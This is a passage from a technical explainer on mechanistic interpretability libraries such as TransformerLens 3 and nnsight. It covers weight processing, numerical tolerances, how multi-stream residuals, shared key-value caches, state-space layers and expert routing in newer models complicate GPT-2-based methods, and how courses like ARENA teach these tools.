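The older TransformerLens avoided the naming problem by using a single implementation, but someone had to fit each new architecture into it. Larson calls this the biggest difficulty with versions 1 and 2. Support fell behind the models people wanted to study, and any difference from HuggingFace's version could hide a bug. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. Version 3.0, designed by the previous maintainer, Bryce Meyer, and released in April 2026, supported 48 architectures.

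TransformerLens 3 loads the HuggingFace model and wraps it with an adapter, a Python class that records where each part of the model is. For GPT-2, the adapter maps `blocks` to `transformer.h` and defines how the fused matrix `c_attn` splits into queries, keys and values. TransformerLens' *Contributing* calls writing an adapter "mostly bookkeeping". The contributor finds each component in HuggingFace's code, points the matching TransformerLens component at it, and adds rules for reshaping weights that use a different layout.

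TransformerLens 3 wraps the original HuggingFace model but still does some of the computing in its own code. For example, to put a hook point on GPT-2's attention scores, it has to compute the scores in its own attention code. The adapter has to supply the right settings for that code, and a wrong setting changes the results. TransformerLens tests each adapter's outputs against HuggingFace's and publishes which models have passed.

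TransformerLens 3 makes weight processing optional for the same goal, because processing by default would make the weights differ from HuggingFace's as soon as the model loaded. Students now turn it on by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

### What compatibility mode restores

Compatibility mode restores the older weight processing and the older meanings of some hook names. For example, `hook_attn_in` and `hook_mlp_in` again hold the residual stream before normalization, and when `z` arrives as 768 numbers, compatibility mode splits it into 12 heads of 64.

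Some architectures don't fit the older names. According to TransformerLens, the names for a layer's input refer to the residual stream after attention in OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which normalize after a layer. DeepSeek's latent attention has no separate input for queries, keys and values, so the hook points for those inputs don't exist. A student who turns on compatibility mode to get the familiar names should check what those names refer to in any model unlike GPT-2.

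The library's tests use three versions of GPT-2: a plain bridge with the original weights, one in full compatibility mode, and one in compatibility mode with `no_processing=True`, which keeps the original weights. Students can use the same three versions to find the cause of a surprising result. If the result appears only in full compatibility mode, the weight processing caused it. If it appears in both compatibility-mode versions but not in the plain bridge, the way compatibility mode handles hooks caused it.

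### How closely the logits should match

Even a correct adapter won't always match HuggingFace exactly, because computers round after each operation and the two may do the operations in a different order. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives the largest difference to expect from rounding in one forward pass:

| Precision | Attention code | Largest expected difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
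| 32-bit | eager | 0.00005 |
| 32-bit | PyTorch's faster version | 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 | eager | 0.01 |

With 32-bit numbers and eager attention, the page treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious.

The bfloat16 threshold is stricter than it looks because this 16-bit format keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, its numbers are 0.125 apart, so if HuggingFace returns a logit of −30 and TransformerLens returns the next possible value, the difference is more than 12 times the threshold. Logits of that size can pass only if they are identical. GPT-2's original logits are often −30 or lower, so a student who loads it in bfloat16 could mistake a single rounding step for a bug. It is better to run such comparisons in 32-bit.

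### Separating bugs from rounding

A small difference can still come from a real mistake, such as the wrong value for the tiny constant under a norm's square root. Suppose the vector entering the final RMSNorm has a mean square of 1, and the adapter uses $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. The normalized vector shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 10^{-6}}{1 + 10^{-5}}} \approx 1 - 4.5\times 10^{-6}$$

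A logit of 20 then changes by 0.00009, which is just below the level that TransformerLens calls suspicious.

Running both models in 64-bit precision settles the question. Rounding errors in 64-bit numbers are about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit ones, so a difference caused by rounding should almost vanish. The wrong constant would still change the logit by 0.00009. (The test assumes that neither model drops to 32 bits for some internal step, which would bring back the larger rounding errors.)

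To locate a bug, the documentation recommends starting with a single token and comparing the two models layer by layer until their values first differ. It compares the residual stream after block $i$, counting from 0, with `hidden_states[i+1]` in HuggingFace's output. This is wrong for GPT-2's last block because HuggingFace applies the final LayerNorm before storing the last entry, so the values differ even when everything works. Reading `transformer.h[11].output` with nnsight gives the right tensor.

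The documentation also lists common mistakes, roughly from most to least frequent. These are some of them:

| Mistake in the adapter | What it looks like |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong rotation speeds for rotary embeddings | queries, keys and values match, but the logits don't |
| Wrong number of key-value heads | queries, keys and values match, but attention's output doesn't |
| Missing scale factor on the embeddings, as in Gemma | differences from the first layer on |
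| Missing offset in RMSNorm's gain | the residual stream is off by a constant factor |
| Missing cap on the logits | extreme logits are wrong |
| Missing cap on the attention scores | each position attends almost entirely to one token |
| Wrong constant under the square root | tiny differences after each norm |
| Ordinary MLP in place of a gated one | the first MLP's output is wrong |

The list also summarizes how current models differ from GPT-2, which has none of these features except the constant. A student who has learned only GPT-2 would make most of these mistakes when writing Llama or Gemma from memory. For example, Gemma stores each RMSNorm gain minus 1, so code that multiplies by the stored number uses the wrong gain, even though the formula looks right.

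### Processing weights at low precision

For mixture-of-experts models, TransformerLens recommends skipping weight processing or using higher precision. Folding multiplies every weight in the next layer by a gain and stores the result, and rounding that result to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%. The original model also rounds when it multiplies activations by the gain, so the folded model isn't necessarily less accurate. But its rounding errors are different, and in a mixture-of-experts model they can send a token to a different expert.

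A student who needs folded weights should therefore load the model in 32-bit precision. Otherwise they can keep the original weights and apply the gain by hand, as in the attribution example for " Mary" and " John".

### The case for each approach

People who favor a single implementation want to write analysis code once and use it on every model. One implementation guarantees that the attention pattern, the MLP neurons and the residual stream are always available under the same names. Dumas, who took the other approach, credits this design with a clean interface and reliable hooks. Nanda argues in the notes to TransformerLens that many important open problems need only a small model in a free online notebook. Supporting the newest architectures matters less for those problems.

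The case for using the original code is that people want to know about the model that others use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't have to maintain model code to run an experiment. Their design separates the experiment from the software that runs the model, so another group can repeat the experiment without rebuilding the whole setup. nnsight also works on any PyTorch network, including ones that aren't transformers.

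The paper's measurements give some support to the claim that copying a model takes extra time. Loading Llama 3.1 8B took 20.6 seconds with a 2024 version of TransformerLens and 6.0 seconds with nnsight, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights. Activation patching then took about a third of a second with either library. Patching GPT-2 XL took 0.21 seconds with TransformerLens and 0.07 with nnsight, although the paper names loading as the only exception to comparable speeds. None of these differences would matter much to a student running a few prompts.

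For a beginner studying GPT-2, consistent names matter more than exact agreement with HuggingFace, since differences in the fifth decimal place won't change any conclusion. Agreement becomes more important when the student makes a claim about a particular recent model. With nearly every bug in the adapter table, the model would still produce plausible activations, and a student without the original to compare against could mistake an effect of the bug for a finding.

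TransformerLens 3 and nnterp both put common names on top of HuggingFace's code, so students no longer have to choose between the two benefits. They do lose a single implementation to read from start to finish. That loss is smaller than it sounds, because the old implementation had to handle dozens of architectures, while HuggingFace's GPT-2 file handles only GPT-2. A student can print its attention code with `.source` and match each line to a term in the attention formula.

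## Production models: several residual streams, expert routing and fused kernels

Libraries that wrap the original code can load models that differ from GPT-2 far more than Llama does. DeepSeek V4, an open model, is a good test of what a student learned on GPT-2. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Its layers still add vectors to a running state, but that state has four streams instead of one.

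### Four streams instead of one

V4-Flash has 43 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, so there are 86 layers in all. Let $k$ count them from 0, and let $f_k$ be layer $k$ together with its normalization. GPT-2's update and V4's are

$$x^{k+1} = x^k + f_k(x^k) \qquad\qquad X^{k+1} = M_k X^k + \beta_k\, f_k(\alpha_k X^k)$$

$X^k$ is a matrix with four rows, one per stream, and 4,096 columns. The four read weights $\alpha_k$ combine the streams into the layer's input vector. The four write weights $\beta_k$ set how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and the 4 × 4 matrix $M_k$ mixes the streams. The streams start as four copies of the token embedding. At the end, a step that NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model* lists as `hc_head` combines them into one vector for the final norm.

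*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. The model computes the weights for each token from that token's streams. Read weights lie between 0 and 1, and write weights between 0 and 2. The entries of $M_k$ are never negative, and each row and column sums to 1. Earlier hyper-connections did not constrain the mixing matrices this way, and in a 27-billion-parameter test model the product of many such matrices amplified signals up to 3,000 times.

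### What "the residual stream at layer 10" can mean

In GPT-2 the phrase has one meaning. In V4 it has at least four:

| Candidate | Numbers per token | Useful for | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four streams | 16,384 | copying the whole state into another run | four times the memory |
| One stream | 4,096 | comparing the streams | the others may hold the same information |
| The sum of the streams | 4,096 | following a running total | no layer takes it as input |
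| The vector a layer reads, $\alpha_k X^k$ | 4,096 | explaining that layer | the next layer reads a different mixture |

The sum of the four streams behaves most like GPT-2's residual stream. Because each column of $M_k$ sums to 1, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. Layer $k$ changes the total only by adding its output $o_k$ times the sum of the four write weights.

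Activation patching has to replace the vectors in all four residual streams. If a student copies a surname's vector from one prompt to another in only one stream, the other three still carry the old surname. To use the logit lens, the student also has to choose how to combine the four vectors, because the unembedding accepts only one.

### Attribution with a weight for every layer

Direct logit attribution still works, with one extra number per layer. Write $\alpha_f$ for the final read weights and $N$ for the number of layers. Expanding the update rule, as Xie and colleagues do, and then applying the final read gives

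$$h = \alpha_f X^N = c_{emb}\, W_E[t] + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k\, o_k, \qquad c_k = \alpha_f\, M_{N-1} \cdots M_{k+1}\, \beta_k$$

A row of four numbers times some 4 × 4 matrices times a column of four numbers is a single number. Each layer's output therefore reaches the end multiplied by $c_k$, and its attribution to a logit difference is

$$\frac{c_k\,(o_k \odot w)\cdot \delta}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}$$

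The embedding's weight $c_{emb}$ is the sum of the final read weights, because all four streams start equal and mixing equal streams doesn't change them.

A made-up model with two streams, two layers and one-coordinate vectors shows the effect. The embedding is 1, the layers output 4 and 2, and the write weights are $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. The second layer's mixing matrix keeps 0.75 of each stream in place and moves 0.25 to the other. The final read weights are $(0.2, 0.8)$.

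| Source | Output | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 0 | 4 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Running the model directly takes the streams from $(1, 1)$ to $(7, 3)$ and then $(7, 6)$, and the final read gives 6.2, the sum of the last column. Adding the outputs as in GPT-2 would give 7.

For one token position in V4-Flash, working backwards from the end gives all the weights in one pass:

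```python
weight = read_final                   # shape (4,)
for k in reversed(range(86)):
    coef[k] = weight @ write[k]       # one number
    weight = weight @ mix[k]
coef_embed = weight.sum()             # should equal read_final.sum()
```

Some implementations may store the transpose of $M_k$. The last line can't show whether the matrix is transposed, because its rows and columns both sum to 1. Comparing the sum of the weighted outputs with the vector entering the final norm can reveal the error.

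Predicting an ablation's effect from these attributions requires one more assumption than in GPT-2, that the read, write and mixing weights of later layers stay fixed. Later layers compute these weights from the streams, so removing an earlier layer's output can change them. The student can first hold the weights at their original values, as the earlier experiment held $\sigma$ fixed, and then let the model recompute them to see how much the changes matter.

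The same algebra changes how layers affect each other. In GPT-2, everything layer 2 writes is available to layer 9 at full strength. In V4, layer $k$'s output reaches the input of layer $j$ multiplied by $\alpha_j M_{j-1}\cdots M_{k+1}\beta_k$, a factor that differs from token to token. Students who calculate a composition score from the heads' weight matrices leave this factor out.

### How models use the four streams

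Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams and tested whether the streams could substitute for each other. They set two streams to zero, measured how much the predictions changed, then restored one of the two. They kept the mixing weights frozen throughout.

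Within the pair of streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage on average and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, so the two were largely redundant. Within the pair 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%. Finding little change after zeroing one stream is therefore weak evidence that the stream does nothing. However, the model was not very capable, passing the researchers' knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, and a production model may divide the work differently.

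*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) found a more lopsided division. It trained sparse dictionaries on all four streams together, and from layer 4 onward most of the features' strength was in one stream, which layers also read from and wrote to most.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined V4-Flash itself at all 86 layers, and its subtitle describes the result as "selective routing and near-identity mixing". Because the mixing is near-identity, dropping $M_k$ from the formula is fine over a few layers, but it is risky over 86. If every matrix kept 99% of each stream in place and spread the rest evenly, only about half of a stream's original content would remain there at the end.

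Some newer models drop the mixing between streams. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a 15-billion-parameter model. The loss was 1.678 with one ordinary stream, 1.659 with mHC, and 1.660 with four streams that never mix. Tencent's Hy4 preview uses the version without mixing. Without mixing, $c_k$ simplifies to $\alpha_f \beta_k$ and each stream is again an exact running sum.

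DeepSeek changed the rule again in September 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), each layer reads the streams with weights that the model computed one step earlier. The attribution formula still holds, but students have to pair each layer with the right read weights when recomputing its input.

NVIDIA's page describes a fallback that averages the four residual streams instead of using the learned read weights. According to the same page, NVIDIA's blocks follow HuggingFace's version, which has the learned weights. A student should check which of the two runs, because they compute different functions under the same name.

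### Token information that enters late

GPT-2 looks up a token's embedding once, at the bottom. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, supply token information again in every block. As Raschka describes it, the model prepares a small vector for each layer from the token's ID and its ordinary embedding. After the MLP, the block uses the residual stream to gate that vector, projects it to full width, normalizes it and adds it:

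$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l + p^l$$

For attribution, $p^l$ adds one term per block. E2B has 35 blocks, so the student needs 35 more terms than the GPT-2 recipe provides.

Patching needs more care. Suppose a student copies the surname's residual vector after block 6 from the "Carroll" prompt into the "Hart" prompt. In GPT-2, later blocks get all their information about that position from the copied vector. In E2B, blocks 7 onward still receive their per-layer vectors for "Hart", so the student has to replace those too to change the surname completely.

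DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further with a memory called Engram, which looks up vectors for sequences of two, three and four tokens in very large tables. Its two Engram modules have 196 billion parameters between them. With Engram, attention is no longer the only component that carries information from one position to another. At the second token of "Harry Potter", for example, the model can fetch a vector for the whole name without any head attending to "Harry".

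### Keys and values from other layers

The last 20 blocks of Gemma 4 E2B reuse keys and values from the first 15. Each takes them from the nearest of those 15 that has the same type of attention, either over a local window or over the whole text.

If the student patches the residual stream at the surname's position after block 20, the final prediction does not change at all, whatever the edit. The edit can reach later positions only through that position's keys and values, which the model computed in block 15 or before. In GPT-2, a null result at that depth would suggest that later heads no longer fetch anything from the surname, but in E2B it follows from the architecture and is not evidence about what the model learned.

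DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a less strict version of the same limit. The top 20 of its 40 blocks take their long-range keys and values from the output of block 20, but compute their own for nearby tokens. An edit in block 30 can therefore reach other tokens only through the local attention windows.

Some models also merge keys with values. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) examines global attention layers in Gemma 4 that use one tensor for both, and DeepSeek V4 does the same. Apart from rotation and normalization, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are then the same matrix. This weakens the separation GPT-2 has between where a head looks ($W_{QK}$) and what it copies ($W_{OV}$), because any change to the shared matrix during training affects both.

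### Attention over blocks of tokens

DeepSeek V4 saves memory by merging the key-value cache entries of neighboring tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 41 layers with long-range attention. In 20 of them, each merged entry represents 128 tokens. In the other 21, each entry covers fewer tokens, and a small separate network scores the entries and passes only the 512 highest-scoring ones to the attention heads.

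Most columns of an attention heatmap for a long text would therefore stand for groups of tokens, so no entry would show how much a head attends to a single distant word. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because the group may have been irrelevant to the head, or the scoring network may have filtered it out before the head could compare it with the query.

Short prompts are convenient but misleading because they avoid all of this. A query can use only complete earlier groups, so with the 15-token " Mary" and " John" prompt, the layers that merge tokens in groups of 128 have no merged entries. They attend only to the recent tokens that V4 keeps separately. An experiment on that prompt can show how V4 handles short texts, but it doesn't run the mechanism that lets the model read a million tokens.

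V4 also has learned attention sinks, like gpt-oss.

### State-space layers

Some models replace part or all of their attention with state-space layers, of which Mamba is the best-known type. Such a layer keeps no keys or values. It carries a state of fixed size along the text, lets it decay a little at each token, and adds the new input. For one head of Mamba-2, leaving out a step size that rescales each input,

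$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + B_t^{\top} x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t H_t = \sum_{s\le t} \underbrace{(a_{s+1}\cdots a_t)\,(C_t\cdot B_s)}_{\text{weight of token } s \text{ at } t}\; x_s$$

Here $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the layer computes $a_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token. The sum on the right looks like attention, with $C_t$ as the query and $B_s$ as the key. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) developed this view. In TransformerLens, `compute_effective_attention()` builds the matrix of weights for Mamba-2 (*transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module*).

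Some habits from reading attention patterns don't apply to this matrix. There is no softmax, so weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. With $C_t \cdot B_s = 1$ throughout and a decay of 0.5, the weights at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which already sum to 1.75. A bright first column can't mean that a head is placing unneeded attention on the first token, because the layer doesn't have to put weight on any token.

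Editing the matrix also doesn't change the model's output, because TransformerLens calculates the matrix after the run. To cut the link between two tokens, the student has to change the recurrence. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues did this for both versions of Mamba in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapting a method that blocks attention between chosen tokens. They found that some patterns of factual information flow varied between Mamba models.

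Libraries support these models less fully. According to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*, state-space models lack the hooks and weights that the library's standard checks require, so they can skip those checks and rely on separate tests.

### When a rounding error picks a different expert

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of the few experts its router picks, each with a weight $g_e$:

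$$\mathrm{MoE}(u) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } n} g_e(u)\, E_e(u)$$

Expert routing helps with attribution because each chosen expert adds its own term. But selecting experts can make the output jump, whereas GPT-2's output changes smoothly with its activations. Suppose a router picks one expert, and the two best score 2.004 and 2.001. In bfloat16, numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so the two scores round to the same value and a tiny difference upstream decides which expert the router picks. If one expert outputs $(3, 0)$ and the other $(0, 3)$, that difference changes the layer's output completely.

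TransformerLens reports a standard deviation of 0.002 for Mixtral's logit errors at half precision, but this small figure doesn't rule out rare large errors. It would be the same if 9,999 logits in 10,000 were exact and one was off by 0.2. Before interpreting a small difference between two runs, a student should compare which experts each run used.

Ablations need the same check, because removing an attention head may change which experts a later router picks. The measured effect then includes the effect of switching experts. Rerunning the ablation with the original experts forced on separates the effect of the switch from the head's other effects. The second run is unnecessary for the first few blocks of DeepSeek V4, where a fixed table picks the experts from the token's ID.

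A prompt's result can even depend on the other prompts in its batch, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding. DeepSeek wrote its own routines so that a token gets identical results whatever else is in the batch. Most software doesn't guarantee this, so a student whose result changes with the batch size may be seeing a token routed to a different expert, not a bug.

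### Fused kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Simple model code launches one kernel per operation and writes every intermediate result to the GPU's main memory, where a hook can read it. A fused kernel does several operations at once and keeps the intermediate results in small, fast memory on the chip.

FlashAttention, the best-known example, never stores the attention pattern. It goes through the keys in groups and keeps three running values for each query: the highest score so far, the sum of exponentials, and the weighted sum of value vectors. If the scores are 1, 2 and 4 and the values are 10, 20 and 30, then after the first two keys the highest score is 2, the sum of exponentials is $e^{-1} + 1 = 1.368$, and the weighted sum is 23.68. The third key raises the highest score to 4, so the kernel multiplies both sums by $e^{-2}$ and adds the new terms, giving 1.185 and 33.20.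 Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of exponentials gives 28.0, the same result ordinary attention gets by storing the weights 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 and applying them to the values.

At 100,000 tokens, a full attention pattern at 16-bit precision would take 20 GB per head, so it makes sense not to store it. A student who wants the whole pattern has to run the slower eager code. Often one row is enough, such as the weights at the final position, and the student can compute it from that position's query and the cached keys with 100,000 dot products instead of billions. Changing the pattern still requires the eager code.

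DeepSeek fuses much more than attention. V4 would otherwise need hundreds of small operations, most of which the company replaced with fused kernels. One kernel runs the whole expert layer, so the neuron values between an expert's two matrices never reach main memory. For V4.1-Flash, another kernel updates the four streams, mixes them and computes the next weights. Hooking MLP neurons or read weights therefore requires a slower implementation of the same mathematics, with slightly different rounding. The server program vLLM has separate implementations of V4 for NVIDIA and AMD hardware.

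### Quantized weights

V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in FP4, a four-bit number format. Apart from the sign, FP4 has only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each small group of weights shares a scale factor.

DeepSeek trained V4 with its experts quantized to FP4, so the quantized weights are the real model. But a student who quantizes Llama to four bits to fit it on a laptop gets only an approximation of the Llama that others study.

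Folding gains into FP4 weights is also awkward. Multiplying a stored weight of 3 by a gain of 1.1 gives 3.3, which rounds back to 3, so the gain is lost. The shared scale can't absorb the gain either if its group covers inputs with different gains. The student has to convert the weights to a wider format before folding, and 16-bit weights take four times the memory.

### Inference servers

Companies run large models on inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang, which rearrange the work to keep GPUs busy. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why one can't just attach a hook to them:

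- The server joins tokens from different requests end to end. A prompt of five tokens and one of three become a tensor with eight rows, and the last position of the first prompt is row 4.
- It splits long prompts into chunks, so a hook runs several times per prompt. Code that overwrites its saved value keeps only the last chunk.
- It divides each layer among several GPUs. Before they combine their results, each GPU holds only part of the layer's output.
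- It can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it, which makes hooks that run only under certain conditions difficult.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It captured only the residual stream after one block's MLP, a point where the GPUs have already combined their results. It reports processing 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU machine. At that speed, ten such machines collect activations for 3 billion tokens in about six hours, and the compressed activations take up roughly 33 TB. Goodfire used the data to train a sparse autoencoder and then steered the model's reasoning with the features it found.

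Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, released a more general tool, interp-engine, on August 31, 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points that work on models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including ones with several residual streams. The tool runs on vLLM, and Lin reports that it has over 40 times the throughput of HuggingFace's Transformers on V4-Flash and ran the Jacobian lens about seven times faster with the same outputs. Neuronpedia also compared the tool's outputs with those of other libraries on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those libraries.

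The post *vLLM-Lens* benchmarks another tool built on vLLM. The tool so far reads and changes only the residual stream. It generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model, while saving one layer's activations, 8.1 times faster than HuggingFace's code and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. Its developers had tuned it on the same computers they used for the test, and they expected a coming version of nnsight to match its speed on a single GPU.

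All these speed figures come from the tools' makers and measure large jobs. Someone running ten prompts through GPT-2 would hardly notice the difference. Students benefit more from having standard hook names on fast servers, which makes it practical to repeat a GPT-2 experiment on a model like V4-Flash.

### Which lessons from GPT-2 still hold

| Lesson from GPT-2 | In these newer models |
| --- | --- |
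| Compare log probabilities or logit differences, not single logits | holds |
| A norm's gain can fold into the next linear layer | holds; DeepSeek does it in V4.1-Flash's mixing step |
| The final vector is a sum of layer outputs | needs a weight per layer in V4 and an extra term per block in Gemma 4 E2B |
| Attributions predict ablations if $\sigma$ stays fixed and later layers don't respond | the mixing weights and the chosen experts must stay fixed too |
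| $W_{OV}$ shows what a head writes | needs the read and write weights in V4 |
| One vector holds everything the model carries forward at a position | fails |
| A later head can read any earlier change to the stream | fails with shared keys and values |
| Each column of an attention pattern is a token | fails for V4's long-range attention |
| Only attention moves information between positions | fails with Engram and state-space layers |

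The lessons that still hold, or need only a correction, are mostly algebra that a student can rederive from the new update rule. Those that fail are mostly beliefs about where information can be, and they are harder to notice because the old experiment still runs and returns a number. It is worth drawing every path by which one position can affect another before patching an unfamiliar model.

Students can practice on Peng and colleagues' four-stream model instead of one with 284 billion parameters. Its weights are published, and it is about the size of GPT-2 Large, so it fits on a single ordinary GPU.

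## How courses teach with these libraries and what is known about what students learn

Students usually start with GPT-2 and a set of exercises rather than a model like DeepSeek V4. The best-known exercises come from ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training program that publishes its material for free. The TransformerLens project recommends them to newcomers, so ARENA's choices about what to teach affect many people who never attend the program.

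### From a hand-built GPT-2 to nnsight

ARENA students first write GPT-2 in PyTorch. They then learn TransformerLens by looking for induction heads, such as one that copies "Potter" after a second "Harry". In later exercises, they rebuild the known circuit for the " Mary" and " John" task using direct logit attribution, activation patching and path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving the first component's other effects unchanged.

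nnsight comes in with function vectors. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", some of the model's activations encode the task of giving opposites. Students turn such activations into a vector, add it to a prompt without examples, and check whether the model now answers with an opposite. According to arena-in-12-weeks, an unofficial companion to the course, these exercises use GPT-J, whose 6 billion parameters take up about 12 GB. Students need a large GPU or remote access through NDIF.

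Writing GPT-2 themselves before using TransformerLens protects students from some misunderstandings. Their code needs a gain and a bias for every LayerNorm to load OpenAI's weights. If the copy they later load from TransformerLens has neither, they have a reason to ask where those parameters went.

The step to nnsight is more confusing because the library and the architecture change together. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel and uses rotary embeddings. A student who can't find the residual stream between attention and the MLP might blame nnsight, even though no layer in GPT-J uses such a vector. Doing one nnsight exercise on GPT-2 first would separate the two changes.

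### Which GPT-2 the exercises load

ARENA's developers scheduled their latest large revision for March 1, 2026, about a month before TransformerLens 3 changed the loading defaults. *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, the notes for the TransformerLens exercises in ARENA's companion, arena-in-12-weeks, loads models with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, which folds and centers the weights. Version 3 still includes the deprecated `HookedTransformer` class, so old notebooks should keep giving students processed weights.

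TransformerLens's quick-start example uses `TransformerBridge`, so the model has HuggingFace's weights. A newcomer who runs that example and then follows the link to ARENA can load two different versions of GPT-2 without noticing, although the import line shows which version is being used.

If a student replaces the old loader with the new one in an existing notebook, the notebook's attribution and ablation results can change unless the student also turns on compatibility mode.

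### How ARENA's exercises get written

Callum McDougall, who wrote much of ARENA's interpretability material, starts from existing code such as a demo notebook, replicates the result, and then divides the working solution into exercises. Each exercise should test one idea, and anything that slowed McDougall down during the replication is likely to become a hint. For the function vector exercises, McDougall first planned to extract a vector in one forward pass and insert it in another, then realized that nnsight could do both in a single pass. McDougall drew a diagram to understand this and added it to the course, along with an exercise on combining the two steps.

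This method is good at finding what is difficult about the research but less likely to find what the library hides. If TransformerLens has folded the gain into the unembedding, the developer gets the right attribution on the first try and has no reason to write a hint about the folding. Automated tests have a similar weakness, because a student's function can pass on a processed GPT-2 and still fail on Llama.

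The 2026 revision added eight sets of exercises, five of them in a new chapter on alignment. In some, students again build something by hand before using a library. For example, they write their own attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features influence each other and the output, before using the circuit-tracer package. In another exercise, students explain why adding a vector to a model's activations failed to steer it. An exercise on a failed attribution would also suit the TransformerLens material.

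ARENA used to tell students to write the code without AI assistance, because working out the exact matrix multiplications in attention shows them how the parts fit together. McDougall now suggests that more students use a language model to speed through the material and complete only selected exercises themselves. Students who do this should still read the loading code closely, because its arguments determine which version of GPT-2 they study.

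### Self-study and university courses

Nanda directs people studying alone to the same tutorials. He recommends spending at least a third of the time writing code and experimenting, and aiming to understand about 80% of the solutions. He advises students who go on to replicate a paper to ask where its technique would fail, and then test how well its claims transfer to other models. Doing both would expose many of the conventions that hold only for GPT-2, but students reach this stage only after the beginners' exercises.

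Neural Mechanics, a course at Northeastern University, relies on nnsight's remote service, NDIF. Each team combines a PhD student from another field, computer scientists and a mentor from the Bau Lab, and aims to write a publishable paper on how language models encode a concept from that field (Northeastern University, 2026). In week 1, students set up an NDIF key (Bau, 2026, *Week 1*) and use the logit lens. They use steering in week 2 but don't reach activation patching until week 5 or circuits until week 8.

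The first hands-on exercise in Northeastern University's *Week 1* needs no code. Students enter a French-to-Chinese translation prompt on a web page and look for English words in the middle layers of a model such as Llama 2. They then design experiments to test whether the model really works through English or the unembedding just favors English words, which is a good question to ask early about the logit lens.

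The formulas in the same tutorial are less careful. In slightly different notation, they are

$$x_1 = x_0 + \mathrm{Attn}_1(x_0) + \mathrm{MLP}_1(x_0), \qquad \text{intermediate logits} = W_U\, x_L$$

and Northeastern University's *Week 2* repeats the first one. Both leave out normalization. The first also has the MLP read $x_0$, which is right for parallel models like GPT-J but wrong for GPT-2 and Llama 2. A student who programmed the second formula with HuggingFace's weights for Llama 2 would leave out the final norm's gain, which could change even the ranking of the words.

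The University of Amsterdam's project course for 2025/26 requires only some Python. In *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, Carcassi says the goal is to apply existing libraries, not to understand the techniques in detail. Groups study the same small model with different techniques and then compare their findings. Carcassi planned to use a model of a small, well-defined environment, such as mazes, so that students would have some idea of what its weights might contain. If two groups disagree, they have a reason to check whether one of them misread a tool's output. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that all the groups make, such as one caused by loading the model the same way.

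### Notional machines

Programming teachers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. *The black box inside the glass box* (du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk, 1981) defined a notional machine as "the idealized model of the computer implied by the constructs" of a programming language. A Python beginner, for instance, learns about a machine that runs one line after another and stores values under names, and can ignore that the processor works quite differently.

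Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues (2020), in *Notional Machines in Computing Education*, reviewed 226 papers on notional machines. They traced the idea to lessons in Edinburgh on Logo, a programming language for children. The manual drew a command as a worker with ears for the inputs and a mouth for the result. They distinguished the notional machine, which a teacher provides, from the student's mental model, which is personal and incomplete and may not match the notional machine.

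By this definition, the version of GPT-2 that a course presents through TransformerLens is a notional machine. Its components add vectors to one stream, each head has its own matrices, and the layer norms have no learned parameters. du Boulay and colleagues wanted a beginner's machine to be simple and its workings visible. Weight processing makes GPT-2 simpler, and `run_with_cache` makes its workings visible.

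Research on programming gives some reason to worry about simplifications that teachers leave unexplained. Du Boulay and colleagues point out that beginners start with little idea of the notional machine, and Sorva (2012) concludes that they struggle to form good mental models of it. For example, a beginner might read `a = b` as a lasting link, so that changing `b` later also changes `a`. Many programs will still run as expected, so the belief survives until the beginner meets a case where it matters. A student who thinks GPT-2 learned to keep the mean of its residual stream at zero can likewise hold that false belief until it affects their work.

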